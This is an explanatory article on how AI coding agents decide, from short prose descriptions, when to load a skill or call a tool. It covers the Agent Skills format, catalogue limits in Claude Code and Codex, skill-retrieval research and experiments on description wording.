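# Natural-language activation conditions for AI agent skills and tools

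## What an activation condition is, and how skills and tools carry one

A natural-language activation condition is a short piece of prose that an AI agent relies on to decide whether to use one of its skills or tools. An agent here is a language model that acts in steps. It calls tools, reads files, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input text, offers it tools and carries out its calls. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are harnesses for programming.

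In ordinary software, the rule for when something should happen is code that a programmer writes and the computer evaluates. For an agent's skills, the rule is usually a sentence or two of English that only the model interprets. Older research in AI and databases used formal tests for the same purpose.

### Tools and skills

A tool is a function that the agent can call. The harness presents it by name, description and parameters; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives `web_search(query)` as an example. A skill is a folder of written instructions for some kind of task, often with scripts and reference files. The same book compares a tool to a hammer and a skill to "knowing how to frame a house". Some skills hardly need tools. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) mentions review checklists and analysis workflows, which draw mainly on what the model already knows.

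Tools and skills both carry their activation condition in the description. A tool also has a parameter schema, which a harness can use to reject a malformed call, such as a search with no query. But the schema describes how to call the tool, not when to call it. For example, `web_search(query)` doesn't show which questions need a search and which the model can answer from memory, so the tool's author has to explain this in the description or let the model decide.

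In *SoK*, a review of research on agent skills, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface. A skill adds a condition for use, a sequence of steps and a rule for stopping. The two are related much as a system call is to a library routine. They argue that a skill without its condition "cannot self-select" because it holds no information about when to start, though it may work well once someone starts it.

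### A skill file in full

Agent Skills is the most widely used format for skills. Anthropic introduced it on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and released the specification for anyone to use two months later, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic makes agent Skills an open standard* (2025). By April 2026, the project's *Client Showcase* listed 33 compatible products, including Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Mistral Vibe, and agents from the data companies Databricks and Snowflake. Many different models can therefore read the same skill file. According to the project's *Quickstart*, its sample skill works in any compatible agent, but some models may try to answer on their own instead of running the skill's command.

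A skill needs only one file, SKILL.md. Here is a complete one for analysing CSV files, which are plain-text tables with commas between the columns:

```
---
name: csv-analyzer
description: >
  Analyze CSV and other tabular data files: summary statistics,
  derived columns, charts, cleaning. Use when the user has a CSV,
  TSV or Excel file and needs to explore, transform or visualize it,
  even if the request never mentions "CSV" or "analysis".
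---

# CSV analysis

1. Read the header and the first 20 rows. Note the column types.
2. Count the empty cells in each column and report the counts.
3. Compute what the user asked for with a short Python script.
4. If the user wants a chart, label both axes and save it as an image.
5. Write results to a new file. Leave the original unchanged.
```

The skill's name and subject come from the Agent Skills documentation. The description condenses the revised wording in *Optimizing skill descriptions*, an Agent Skills guide for people who write skills. The five steps illustrate what such a procedure might contain.

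The block between the dashed lines is the frontmatter, which software can parse. Everything below it is the procedure, which the author may write in any way. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires two fields in the frontmatter, a name and a description. The name can have up to 64 characters, limited to lowercase letters, digits and hyphens. The description must have between 1 and 1,024 characters and should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. Optional fields hold a licence, environment requirements, a list of tools the skill may use without asking, and free-form metadata. No field holds a condition for software to evaluate. The project's validator checks the frontmatter and the naming rules, so a description that misstates the skill's purpose passes if it is neither empty nor too long.

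Harnesses apply these rules somewhat loosely. In Claude Code, every field is optional, though Anthropic's documentation recommends a description. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent* advises harness developers to log a warning if a skill's name is badly formed, but to load the skill anyway. If the description is missing, it says the harness should skip the skill, because the agent would have nothing to judge it by.

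The guide for skill authors starts from a much shorter description of the CSV skill:

> Process CSV files.

Those 18 characters also satisfy the specification. The revision, at about 300 characters, is more specific about what the skill does, replacing "process" with statistics, derived columns, charts and cleaning. It also broadens when the skill applies, to include Excel files, tab-separated files and requests in which the user never names the format. The guide recommends phrasing a description as an instruction ("Use this skill when...") and focusing on what the user wants to achieve, leaving out how the skill works internally.

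### Why the description comes first

The description matters so much because the agent sees it before the rest of the skill. The format's designers call this progressive disclosure. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context, and the more text the context holds, the less attention each part gets. Harnesses therefore save space by loading a skill in three stages.

When a session starts, the harness searches the skill folders and copies each skill's name and description into a list in the agent's context, called the catalogue. The five numbered steps of `csv-analyzer` stay on disk. Each catalogue entry uses roughly 50 to 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so even dozens of skills take up little room, although harnesses do set limits on the catalogue.

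Suppose a user asks the agent to clean up `customers.csv` and count the rows that lack an email address. The agent sees the request and the catalogue. If it judges that the CSV skill applies, it activates the skill by reading the whole SKILL.md, using either its ordinary file-reading tool or a special tool that the harness provides for loading skills. The recommended limit for the procedure is 5,000 tokens, roughly fifty or more times the size of a catalogue entry. In the last stage, the agent opens scripts and reference files, but only when the procedure refers to them. In Anthropic's example, the agent reads the main file of a PDF skill and then a separate file on forms, because the task is to fill in a form.

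The model decides whether a request calls for a skill. Most harnesses use no keyword matching or other test at this point, according to the Agent Skills guide for developers. The guide suggests including a short instruction with the catalogue that tells the model to load a skill when the task matches its description, but the model judges what counts as a match. Users can bypass this decision by typing a command such as `/csv-analyzer`, which makes the harness load the skill regardless of its description.

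Skill authors often put a section headed "When to use this skill" in the procedure, and the sample PDF skill in the Agent Skills documentation has one. The agent reads that section only after loading the skill, so it can lead the agent to drop a skill it should not have opened, but it cannot get the skill opened. According to the Agent Skills guide for authors, the description "carries the entire burden of triggering".

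### Formal conditions in research on skills

Researchers often define skills mathematically, and their definitions give the activation condition a place of its own. Jiang and colleagues write a skill as a tuple $(C, \pi, T, R)$, where $\pi$ is the procedure, $T$ the rule for stopping, $R$ the interface through which others call the skill, and $C$ the applicability condition:

$$C : O \times G \to \{0, 1\}$$

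Here $O$ is the set of things the agent might observe and $G$ is the set of goals it might have. For each observation and goal, $C$ gives 1 if the skill is appropriate and 0 if not. Jiang and colleagues call this binary output a simplification, since many systems compute a score between 0 and 1 and apply a threshold.

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) splits this condition into an activation condition and applicability constraints, which cover requirements on the environment. For the CSV skill, the activation condition would include the user wanting a table analysed, and the constraints would include the machine being able to run Python. The distinction is useful because software can easily check whether the machine can run Python but has trouble determining what the user wants.

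The notation does not specify how to compute $C$. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, $C$ may be metadata, prose, or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *Skill-Pro* (2026), a method by which agents learn skills from their own experience, uses an English clause. One of its skills applies "When the task begins and no prior information or feedback is available." Somebody or something has to interpret that clause, even though the notation makes $C$ look like a function in a program.

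### Three older kinds of condition

Earlier fields also needed a rule for when to start a behaviour, and they used rules that a machine could compute.

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced options in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. An option is a course of action that lasts for several steps, such as opening a door. It is defined as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The policy $\pi$ chooses the individual actions, $\beta$ gives the probability of stopping in each state, and the initiation set $I$ is the set of states in which the option is available. For opening a door, $I$ contains the states in which a door is present. For a robot that docks with its battery charger, $I$ might contain the states in which the charger is within sight, so the designer doesn't need to work out what the docking routine should do anywhere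 else.

The initiation set $I$ determines only whether an option is available. A separate policy $\mu$ picks one of the options available in the current state, and the agent can learn $\mu$ by estimating how much reward each option leads to. Jiang and colleagues map their condition $C$ onto the initiation set, but the two match only approximately, because $C$ is supposed to show that a skill is appropriate, and an available option may not be. For example, a robot standing in front of a door may be able to open it but have no reason to. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a text on robots whose behaviour people can verify, similarly warns that an initiation set is not interchangeable with the symbolic preconditions that planning programs use.

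AgentSpeak, a programming language for agents that Anand Rao published in 1996, comes from a tradition that describes agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions. An AgentSpeak program consists of plans of this form:

```
event : context <- body
```

The event might be a new goal or a change in what the agent believes. When it occurs, the interpreter collects the plans that have a matching event. It tests each plan's context, a logical formula, against an explicit store of the agent's current beliefs and keeps the plans whose context follows from them. A selection function chooses one of these plans, and the agent starts executing its body.

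Databases have event-condition-action rules. The survey *Active Database Systems* describes the event as something a rule may respond to, the condition as a check of the context in which the event occurred, and the action as the task carried out if the condition is true. A shop's database could use such a rule to reorder a product whenever a sale leaves fewer than ten in stock.

A condition of this kind for the CSV skill is easy to write. Let $r$ be the user's request, and let $F(r) = 1$ if its text contains a file name ending in `.csv`, `.tsv` or `.xlsx`, and $F(r) = 0$ otherwise. The rule is then:

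```
ON  the user sends a request r
IF  F(r) = 1
DO  load csv-analyzer/SKILL.md
```

The same test could serve in the other two frameworks, but a yes would have a different effect in each. As an initiation set, $F$ would make the skill available, but $\mu$ might still not select it. As an AgentSpeak context, $F$ would make the skill a candidate for the selection function. In the database rule, a yes loads the skill without any further choice. The guide's recommended phrase for descriptions, "Use this skill when...", is worded like the database rule.

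Sample requests can test how good $F$ is as a rule. The Agent Skills guide offers some for testing descriptions, sorted by whether the skill should activate. The requests that should not activate it include near-misses, which share words or a topic with the skill but need something else.

| Request | Should the skill activate? | $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Add a profit-margin column to `q4_results.xlsx` | yes | yes |
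| Analyse "my sales CSV" and make a chart | yes | no |
| Make a chart for the boss from "this data file" | yes | no |
| Convert a JSON file to YAML | no | no |
| Update the formulas in an Excel budget | no | no |
| Write a script that copies a CSV into a database | no | no |

$F$ misses two of the three requests that need the skill, because neither contains a file name. It gets the budget request right only because that request doesn't name a file either. The guide recommends putting file paths into test requests, since real users include them, and once the user writes `budget.xlsx`, the rule loads a data analysis skill for a task that involves editing formulas. A longer list of file endings would not help, because the profit-margin request and the budget request differ in the user's purpose, which can't be determined from the file name. The main argument for writing the condition in prose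 is that a language model can recognise that purpose, for example that the CSV skill fits when a user's boss wants a chart from a data file.

### Four requirements on a rule for when to act

$F$ makes mistakes, yet it has properties that people normally expect of a rule, whatever its accuracy. Four of them are worth separating.

A specification is *determinate* if it gives a yes or no for every case. $F$ is determinate, since any request either contains such a file name or doesn't. A score between 0 and 1 becomes determinate once someone sets a threshold. A determinate rule can still be wrong, as the table shows.

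An activation condition is *enforced* if something evaluates it and acts on the result. A database system evaluates its rules every time the relevant event occurs, even if nobody remembers them. If a team wrote $F$ on a wiki page and asked colleagues to follow it, the rule would be just as determinate, but nothing would enforce it.

An activation condition is *stable* if the same text gives the same behaviour across repeated runs of a request, new versions of the model, different harnesses, and the addition of other skills. The value of $F$ depends only on the request, so adding skills does not change it. Adding an option leaves the initiation sets of the existing options unchanged, but $\mu$ may now select the new option where it used to select an old one. Stability therefore depends on how the agent chooses among the candidates as well as on the condition itself.

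And it is *checkable* if a third-party reviewer can tell whether the agent followed it. The reviewer needs the text of the rule, a record of the case as it stood when the agent decided, and a record of what the agent then did. For $F$, a log of requests and loaded skills is enough. The reviewer recomputes $F$ for each request and looks for disagreements with the log, including requests where the answer was yes but no skill loaded. To check an AgentSpeak plan, the reviewer also needs a record of the agent's beliefs at the moment it decided, because the program may have overwritten them since.

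## How an agent gets from a description to loading a skill

The file-name rule $F$ needs only the text of the request. A description goes through more steps before it leads to a decision, and it can change or disappear before the model reads it. Anthropic documents these steps in some detail for Claude Code, and changed several of them during 2026.

### Finding and parsing the file

Claude Code looks for skills in an organisation's managed settings, the user's home folder, the current project and installed plugins. Within a project, it starts in the folder where the user launched it and works up to the top of the repository. According to Anthropic, skills in folders further down load only when the agent first reads or edits a file there. A skill stored under `packages/frontend/` therefore has a second activation condition besides its description, and software checks whether that condition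 is met. Cloud sessions run on another machine, so they can't access skills in the user's home folder.

Harnesses differ in how they handle two skills with the same name. Agent Skills calls it a universal convention that a project's skill overrides the user's own. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* said that in Claude Code the personal skill overrides the project's. Codex keeps both, according to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*. Suppose a user has a personal `csv-analyzer` described as "Process CSV files" and opens a project whose `csv-analyzer` has the long description. Claude Code would offer the model the short description, a harness that follows the convention would offer the long one, and Codex might offer both.

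Next the harness parses the frontmatter, which is in YAML format. Claude Code reads it only if the opening dashes are on the file's first line, and otherwise treats the whole file as procedure. It silently ignores misspelt field names. If the description is missing, it uses the procedure's first paragraph, which may well explain how to do the task but not when to use the skill.

If a skill's YAML is invalid, Claude Code still loads the skill, but with every field empty. The user can still run it by typing `/csv-analyzer`, but the model has no description to match against a request. The parse error appears only if someone starts Claude Code in debug mode or runs its validator. Agent Skills advises harness developers to try to repair the YAML and, if that fails, to skip the skill and log the error.

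The most common cause of parsing failures, according to Agent Skills, is a colon inside an unquoted value, as in "Use this skill when: the user asks about PDFs". The `csv-analyzer` description also has a colon, after "data files", but it parses because the `>` sign before it makes YAML treat the lines below as plain text. Putting the same words on one line without quotation marks would disable automatic activation.

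### Fitting descriptions into the catalogue

An author can keep a skill out of the catalogue by setting `disable-model-invocation: true`, which makes Claude Code leave the skill's description out of the model's context. This is useful for skills that only the user should start, such as a deployment. Users can also hide a skill in their settings or reduce its entry to just the name.

For the rest, Claude Code applies two limits. It joins the description to an optional field called `when_to_use` and cuts the combined text at 1,536 characters. It also limits the whole catalogue to 1% of the model's context window. For a window of 200,000 tokens, that is 2,000 tokens, enough for roughly 15 to 25 skills according to the third-party site claudefa.st. If the catalogue is still too long, Claude Code keeps every skill's name but drops whole descriptions, starting with the skills the user invokes least.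 Users can raise both limits.

Crosley's *The Skills My Agent Could Not See* describes this happening with 84 installed skills, whose descriptions totalled 21,848 characters. Five skills reached the model as names without descriptions, although their files held good ones. Crosley saw no warning and found the problem by accident. Claude Code writes a warning to the debug log when the catalogue overflows, but few users would look there.

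Dropping the least-used descriptions first protects the skills people rely on every day, but it works against rarely needed skills, such as one for restoring a database from backup. That skill may go unused for a year and lose its description early. The model then has less reason to choose it, so its usage count stays low.

Codex has the same problem of space and handles it differently:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
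|---|---|---|
| Catalogue limit | 1% of the context window | About 2% of the context window, or 8,000 characters if the window's size is unknown |
| Contents of an entry | Name, description, `when_to_use` | Name, description, file path |
| First response to overflow | Drops the descriptions of the least-used skills | Shortens descriptions |
| If that isn't enough | Lists bare names | Omits whole skills |
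| Warning | In the debug log | Shown to the user |

Shortening can do harm that is harder to notice than a missing description. Vaughan (2026), in *The 2% Ceiling*, reproduces a Codex warning that it had cut descriptions by an average of 109 characters per skill. If a harness cut that much from the end of the `csv-analyzer` description, this would be left:

```
Analyze CSV and other tabular data files: summary statistics,
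derived columns, charts, cleaning. Use when the user has a CSV,
TSV or Excel
```

The entry still looks usable, but it has lost the clause that extends the skill to requests that don't mention CSV, such as the one from the user whose boss wants a chart from "this data file". Both companies advise authors to put the main use first.

These limits change between versions. According to claudefa.st, earlier releases of Claude Code cut each description at 250 characters. An older OpenAI page set a maximum of 500 characters for Codex, about half of what the Agent Skills specification allows. Vaughan reports that the Codex release of 29 July 2026 stores entries more compactly, so more of them fit. The catalogue can also change during a session, because Claude Code watches the skill folders and picks up changes when someone adds, edits or removes a skill.

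### Searching a library that is too large to list

At 50 to 100 tokens per entry, a catalogue of 80,000 skills would need 4 to 8 million tokens, several times the size of a one-million-token context window. A library that large needs a search step that picks a few candidates for the model to choose from.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRouter*, built such a search system at Alibaba and tested it on about 80,000 skills. It works in two stages. In the first, a model called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, written $f(\text{text})$. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions, so a system can compare a request $r$ with a skill's text $t_i$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

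$$\text{sim}(r, t_i) = \frac{f(r) \cdot f(t_i)}{\lVert f(r) \rVert \, \lVert f(t_i) \rVert}$$

SkillRouter computes the embeddings of all the skills in advance. When a request arrives, it computes one more and keeps the 20 nearest skills.

The second stage uses another model, a reranker, which takes the request and one candidate's text together and scores how well they fit. The encoder has to compress each skill's text before the request arrives, so it can lose the detail that determines whether the skill fits. The reranker works from both texts, but it has to process each pair separately, so running it on the whole library would take 80,000 comparisons per request instead of 20.

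Zheng and colleagues used 75 tasks for which experts had marked the skills needed. They measured how often the top-ranked skill was one of those. Before training any model on skills, they tried general-purpose ones, first with the full text of each skill and then with the procedures hidden:

| Search system | Full text | Name and description only |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 0.6 billion parameters | 56.0% | 18.7% |
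| Encoder, 8 billion parameters | 64.0% | 25.3% |
| Encoder and reranker, 8 billion each | 68.0% | 24.0% |

Hiding the procedures lowers accuracy by 37 to 44 percentage points. A typical description in this library has 21 words, while a typical procedure has 704. Many details that distinguish a skill from similar ones therefore appear only in the procedure, and an agent that sees only the catalogue has to choose without them.

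Two further experiments show that part of the loss is avoidable. When Zheng and colleagues trained the small encoder to match tasks with names and descriptions alone, it reached 51.3%, against 65.3% for the same encoder trained on full texts. The gap shrinks to 14 points, which suggests that descriptions hold a good deal of information that an untrained encoder does not use. They also had a language model rewrite descriptions from the procedures. Three search systems that had scored between 24.0% and 27.3% with the original descriptions scored between 52.7% and 61.3% with the rewritten ones, still below their results with full texts. But the model rewrote only the descriptions of the correct skills, which may have made them stand out among thousands of ordinary ones, so improving every skill's description might help less.

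None of these figures applies directly to Claude Code, where the model reads perhaps twenty to a hundred descriptions, with far fewer near-duplicates among them.

The finished SkillRouter, trained on full texts, puts a correct skill first for 74.0% of the tasks. Zheng and colleagues then gave its results to four coding agents, which still saw only names and descriptions until they loaded a skill. The agents completed 14.9% of the tasks with no skills, 27.6% when SkillRouter supplied one skill, and 32.7% with the skills the experts had marked. So a search step can use the full text of skills before the agent loads them, and some of the benefit carries over to task completion.

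Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine Before Acting*, tested SkillRouter's trained encoder on three other sets of tasks. It did better than the untrained encoder it was built from on one set and worse on two. According to the paper, many searches fail because users describe a result, while skills describe how to do things. For example, a request for a report on some legal documents may need a skill for parsing PDFs but mention neither parsing nor PDFs.

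To fix this, they have a language model work out which abilities the task requires and write an imaginary skill for each. They then search with those texts as well as the original request. With a general-purpose encoder, this raised the share of needed skills among the top five results by 8 to 12 percentage points. Searching with the imaginary skills alone gave worse results than searching with the request alone, so the user's own words still contain information that is necessary for the search.

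### Activation as a probability

Even when a complete description reaches the model, the same request can lead it to load the skill in one run and skip it in the next. Activation is therefore better written as a probability than as a yes or no:

$$p_i = P(A_i \mid r, D, x, m, h)$$

$A_i$ is the event that the agent activates skill $i$. Its probability, $p_i$, depends on the request $r$, the catalogue $D$, the conversation so far $x$, the model $m$ and the harness $h$. The activation rate over many repeats of a request under the same conditions is an estimate of $p_i$.

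Users can ask for the same thing in words close to the skill's description or far from it. "Analyse my sales CSV" includes both the file type and the task, but when a user attaches a file and asks "Can you make sense of this?", the model has to infer them.

**The catalogue.** $D$ contains an entry for every available skill, $d_1, \dots, d_n$, and the author of skill $i$ writes only one of them. If a user installs another skill described as "Use for any spreadsheet task", $p_i$ for `csv-analyzer` may fall even though its file hasn't changed. The other skill's author may even have worded that description to capture requests. The author of skill $i$ doesn't fully control $d_i$ either, because the harness may cut text from the description to make room for the others. In Claude Code, $d_i$ also depends on how often the user has invoked each skill.

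Search experiments suggest that similar skills can make the right one harder to find. Zheng and colleagues added 780 skills that resembled the correct ones but did something else, which made the library 1% larger. SkillRouter's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 72.0%, or three tasks out of 75, and a simple keyword search got five fewer tasks right. These differences are small, but *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, also reports that searching one undivided list of skills can get less accurate as the list grows.

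The agent can load a skill at any step, including long after the user's message. In the legal report example, the agent might not discover that it needs to parse PDFs until it opens the folder. Earlier messages also affect whether it loads a skill. Anthropic recommends testing a skill in a fresh session, because the conversation in which someone wrote the skill contains information that the file may lack.

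Models differ in how readily they load skills, and a single model varies between runs because its output is partly random. A new model version can change $p_i$ for every installed skill at once.

**The harness.** Besides building the catalogue, the harness tells the model how to use it. Willison (2025) quotes the instructions in Codex, which call the description the "primary trigger signal" and tell the model to ask a brief question if it is unsure. Another harness might not give this advice. Since version 2.1.286, Claude Code has also instructed the model to run a user's own skill before each commit if the skill is named `verify` or `simplify`, unless the changes only affect documentation or tests. This would apply even to a `verify` skill whose description said it was for checking invoices.

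If a search step comes first, the probability has two factors. Let $S$ be the shortlist that the search returns:

$$p_i = P(i \in S) \cdot P(A_i \mid i \in S)$$

Both factors depend on the same conditions as before. If the search finds a skill for 70% of suitable requests, and the model loads it 90% of the time when it is on the list, the agent activates the skill for 63% of suitable requests. A clearer description may make the model load the skill more often without helping the search find it, especially if the search relies mostly on the procedure.

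### Tasks the agent can do unaided

An agent may skip a skill even when the skill's description matches the request perfectly. According to Agent Skills, agents usually consult a skill only for tasks that need knowledge or abilities they lack. An agent asked to "read this PDF" may use its ordinary file tools instead of the PDF skill. It has more reason to consult a skill when the task involves an unfamiliar programming interface or an uncommon file format.

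This makes sense if the goal is to finish the task. Loading a skill takes an extra step and can add thousands of tokens to the context, and the agent may gain nothing if it already knows what to do. In effect, the agent checks that the description matches and then adds a condition the skill's author didn't write, that the task looks hard enough to need the skill.

The second part causes trouble when a skill exists to make the agent work in a particular way. Any current coding agent can add a profit-margin column to `q4_results.xlsx`, but the `csv-analyzer` procedure requires it to write the result to a new file and leave the original unchanged. An agent that correctly judges it can add the column by itself may skip the skill and overwrite the user's file. Skills for house style, security checks or legal wording have the same weakness, because they are meant to be used on easy tasks too.

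Agent Skills gives no measurements for the claim that agents skip skills they don't need, and results from Liu and colleagues only partly fit it. On one set of tasks, they gave two models the correct skills and let them decide whether to load any. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 61.0% of the tasks with or without the skills, and loaded one in only 40.7% of its runs. This fits the claim if the model could tell that it didn't need them. GPT-5.5 loaded a skill in every run, yet completed slightly fewer tasks with skills than without (66.1% against 69.5%). The tendency to skip unneeded skills therefore seems to vary by model and harness, so an author can't count on an agent either to skip such a skill or to load it.

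### Loading the procedure and keeping it in context

Once the model has chosen a skill, Claude Code inserts the procedure into the conversation as a single message. The procedure may contain shell commands, such as `git diff HEAD` to show recent changes to the code. Claude Code runs these commands and inserts their output before the model reads the procedure. If one fails, Claude Code cancels the whole load, and the model never sees the procedure even if it chose the right skill.

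Once a skill has loaded, its procedure stays in the conversation, and Claude Code doesn't read the file again on later turns. If someone then edits the skill, the catalogue may show the new description while the agent is still following the old procedure. When the agent activates the skill again, Claude Code adds the full procedure if it has changed, and otherwise adds a short note that the skill is already loaded.

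A loaded skill can also drop out of context during a long session. When the conversation fills the context window, Claude Code replaces it with a summary and then restores the procedures of the skills in use, starting with the most recent. It keeps the first 5,000 tokens of each, up to 25,000 tokens in total, which is enough for five long procedures. A sixth would drop out, and to get it back the agent would have to judge its description again, in a conversation that has since changed. Agent Skills advises harness developers to protect loaded skills from this kind of pruning, because the agent carries on without them and shows no visible error. A log entry showing that the agent loaded a skill is therefore weak evidence that it was still following the procedure hours later.

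## What published descriptions say, and how wording changes activation

Many public skills give an agent very little information for deciding when to use them. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 55,315 skills from GitHub and found that 26.4% had no description, although the specification requires one. Another 17.7% had a description of fewer than 20 tokens. "Process CSV files." would be in that group.

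An agent may still match a skill that has no description to a request, because it also sees the skill's name. Gao and colleagues' claim that it never can is therefore too strong. Harnesses differ in how they handle a missing description, so the same file may work in one product and be absent from another.

Names often don't help much either. *Agent Skills: A Data-Driven Analysis* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) examined all 40,285 listings on skills.sh, a large registry, in February 2026. If capitals and punctuation are ignored, 46.3% of the listings shared their name with at least one other, and a few names appeared more than 100 times. The registry had grown from 2,179 listings in 20 days, and the most repeated names suggest reposting or automatic publication from templates. Comparing embeddings of names and descriptions didn't reliably find duplicates, because the descriptions were "often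 short, noisy, and template derived". Two skills with the same name may still contain different procedures, and a user may never install both. The overlap matters more when a search step has to choose from the whole registry.

Descriptions also tend to leave out when a skill does not apply. *SkillAxe* (2026), a method for improving skills written by language models, scores how specifically a description rules out requests. Human-written skills averaged 0.006 and model-written ones 0.085, and 19 of the 22 model-written skills had no exclusions. The method adds exclusions, which raised the average to 0.338. For `csv-analyzer`, an exclusion might read "Do not use for editing formulas or loading data into a database", which covers two of the near-miss requests in the Agent Skills guide.

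To see whether exclusions help, the paper used embeddings to measure how well each description separated its own task from others. The margin was three times as wide for the improved descriptions as for the human-written ones. But the test did not involve an agent choosing a skill. An embedding may also treat an exclusion quite differently from a model that reads it, since "Do not use for editing formulas" shares its main words with a request to edit formulas.

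Tool descriptions have similar problems. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a separate program, called a server, offer tools to a harness. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) labelled the tool descriptions of more than 10,000 MCP servers for "smells", a software engineering term for signs of poor quality, and found them widespread. According to the paper, improving a server's descriptions can give it an advantage over competing servers.

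Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, applied the same idea to 238 SKILL.md files from popular repositories. Over 99% had at least one smell, which is less serious than it sounds because the list has 26 smells, covers the whole file and counts any departure from common writing advice, whether or not it harms the agent's work. The advice came from 29 web sources that sometimes contradicted each other, and Hong and colleagues settled the conflicts by majority vote.

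### Advice for authors

The official Agent Skills guide tells authors to "err on the side of being pushy" by listing the situations in which the skill applies, including the less obvious ones, as the last clause of the `csv-analyzer` description does. The guide also recommends keeping descriptions to between a few sentences and a short paragraph, which limits how many situations they can list.

Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, treats a skill's description as a software interface and its procedure as the implementation. Calling a function through the wrong interface usually produces an error, but a skill with a poor description fails without one. He therefore recommends giving each skill a single responsibility, since a skill that does several things needs a vaguer description that matches each request less well. His example of a weak description is "Handles releases". The better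 version begins "Drafts release notes from the pull requests merged between two version tags" and then lists occasions for using the skill, such as updating a changelog.

Destefanis advises writing in the third person, while the official guide recommends the imperative and discourages "This skill does...". His own example uses the third person for what the skill does ("Drafts release notes") and the imperative for when to use it ("Use when cutting a release"). An author who does the same can mostly follow both guides.

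Neither guide gives measurements for its recommendations. Anthropic uses hundreds of skills internally, but its *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) says that the flexibility of skills "makes it hard to know what works best".

### Experiments that change the wording

In the largest experiment on wording, Gao and colleagues used 600 skills to test how much of a description an agent needs. For the 429 skills whose description was missing or no longer than 40 tokens, a language model first wrote a new one from the skill's procedure.

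A model then split each description into clauses, such as "JWT authentication" or "OAuth 2.0 support". A program removed clauses as long as another model still picked the right skill from six candidates, including a decoy written to sound similar but do something else. Finally, Gao and colleagues installed each skill in Claude Code with its shortened description and tested it on the requests that had worked with the full one.

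| Result in Claude Code | Skills |
|---|---|
| Shortened description worked for every request | 252 (42.0%) |
| Worked after restoring some deleted clauses | 245 (40.8%) |
| Needed the full description | 39 (6.5%) |
| Did not load even with the full description | 64 (10.7%) |

Deleting the clauses made no difference that the test could detect for 252 skills. For 284, the shortened description failed on at least one request, even though the other model had picked the right skill without the deleted text. One likely reason is that the other model was choosing among six candidates, while Claude Code could also do the task without any skill. A clause that isn't needed to tell two skills apart may still make an agent more likely to load one.

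Chance probably explains some of these failures. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not report repeated runs under identical conditions. If an agent loads a skill in 90% of runs, even an unchanged description would pass a three-request test only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time. Gao and colleagues also report that all 536 skills that could load kept their activation, but their procedure guarantees this result because it restored the full version of any description that kept failing.

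The 64 skills that never loaded are harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues suggest that they were obsolete because the model could already do the work alone, but a poor description would also keep a skill from loading.

A much smaller test, SkillBench's *description with examples*, added sample requests to the descriptions of web development skills. SkillBench is an open-source tool that runs the same requests in Claude Code under two configurations and compares which skills load, according to its *Open source A/B testing for AI coding agents*. With "Add hover animations" in the CSS skill's description, the score for one request rose from 50% to 100%. The score fell from 100% to 50% for another request, which needed both the HTML and JavaScript skills. The new example "add form validation" in the HTML description may have led the agent to choose only the HTML skill.

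SkillBench judged the overall effect negative, because most real tasks need several skills. The evidence for this is weak, since scores of 50% and 100% can come from as few as two runs, and a single run would then account for each change. The explanation is still plausible, and if it is correct, an author can't judge a new example by looking at one skill alone.

Anthropic has also tested descriptions, using a tool that checks them against sample requests and suggests edits. *Improving skill-creator* reports better triggering on five of Anthropic's six public document-creation skills. It omits the activation rates, the number of requests, and whether the final test used requests the tool had not seen. If the edits had no effect and each skill were equally likely to get better or worse, there would be an 11% chance of at least five improving. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how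 large the improvement was or which wording changes produced it.

The large gains that Zheng and colleagues got from rewritten descriptions came in search, before any agent decided whether to load a skill.

*Skill Roulette* should provide better evidence on that decision. It is a registered report, a plan that researchers publish before collecting their data, so it has no results yet. Lee and colleagues will vary how much information the name and the description contain, in every combination of these levels:

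| Level | Name | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An arbitrary code | None |
| 2 | Headers | Handles HTTP request headers. |
| 3 | Request headers | Adds: Reads and stores each header sent with the request. |
| 4 | Request header reading | Adds: Use when a server needs to access header values. |

In this example, the agent has to make a web server read the headers sent with each request. Lee and colleagues will run each of the 16 combinations ten times, for four kinds of task and eight pairings of model and harness. Their results should show whether a "Use when" sentence adds anything when the description already says what the skill does, and whether a good description can make up for a meaningless name. In a separate test, they will give one skill a name from one task and a description from another to see which the agent follows.

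With ten runs per combination, the study can detect only large effects. Two combinations must differ by at least 40 percentage points to count as significantly different, and a single comparison has about an even chance of detecting a 25-point drop from a 95% baseline. More runs would help and need not cost much, since Lee and colleagues estimate about $1,900 for all 20,400 planned trials, or roughly 9 cents each. The longer descriptions also contain more information, so the study can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

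The study varies tone separately from the four levels, using instructions outside the description that range from "Use skills where relevant" to "You must use available skills". Lee and colleagues will repeat these trials with the suitable skill removed to test whether stronger instructions also make agents load skills that don't fit.

### How authors compete for attention

Skill authors have a reason to write forcefully: if the agent skips their skill, the user may never find out that it could have helped. *@SKILLS* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how they fill descriptions with trigger phrases. In one example, the author tells the agent to read the skill before opening a file and adds "don't skip because it 'looks like a one-liner'". The description of the main skill from the payments company Stripe contains about 150 words of such conditions, which brings it close to the format's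 limit of 1,024 characters.

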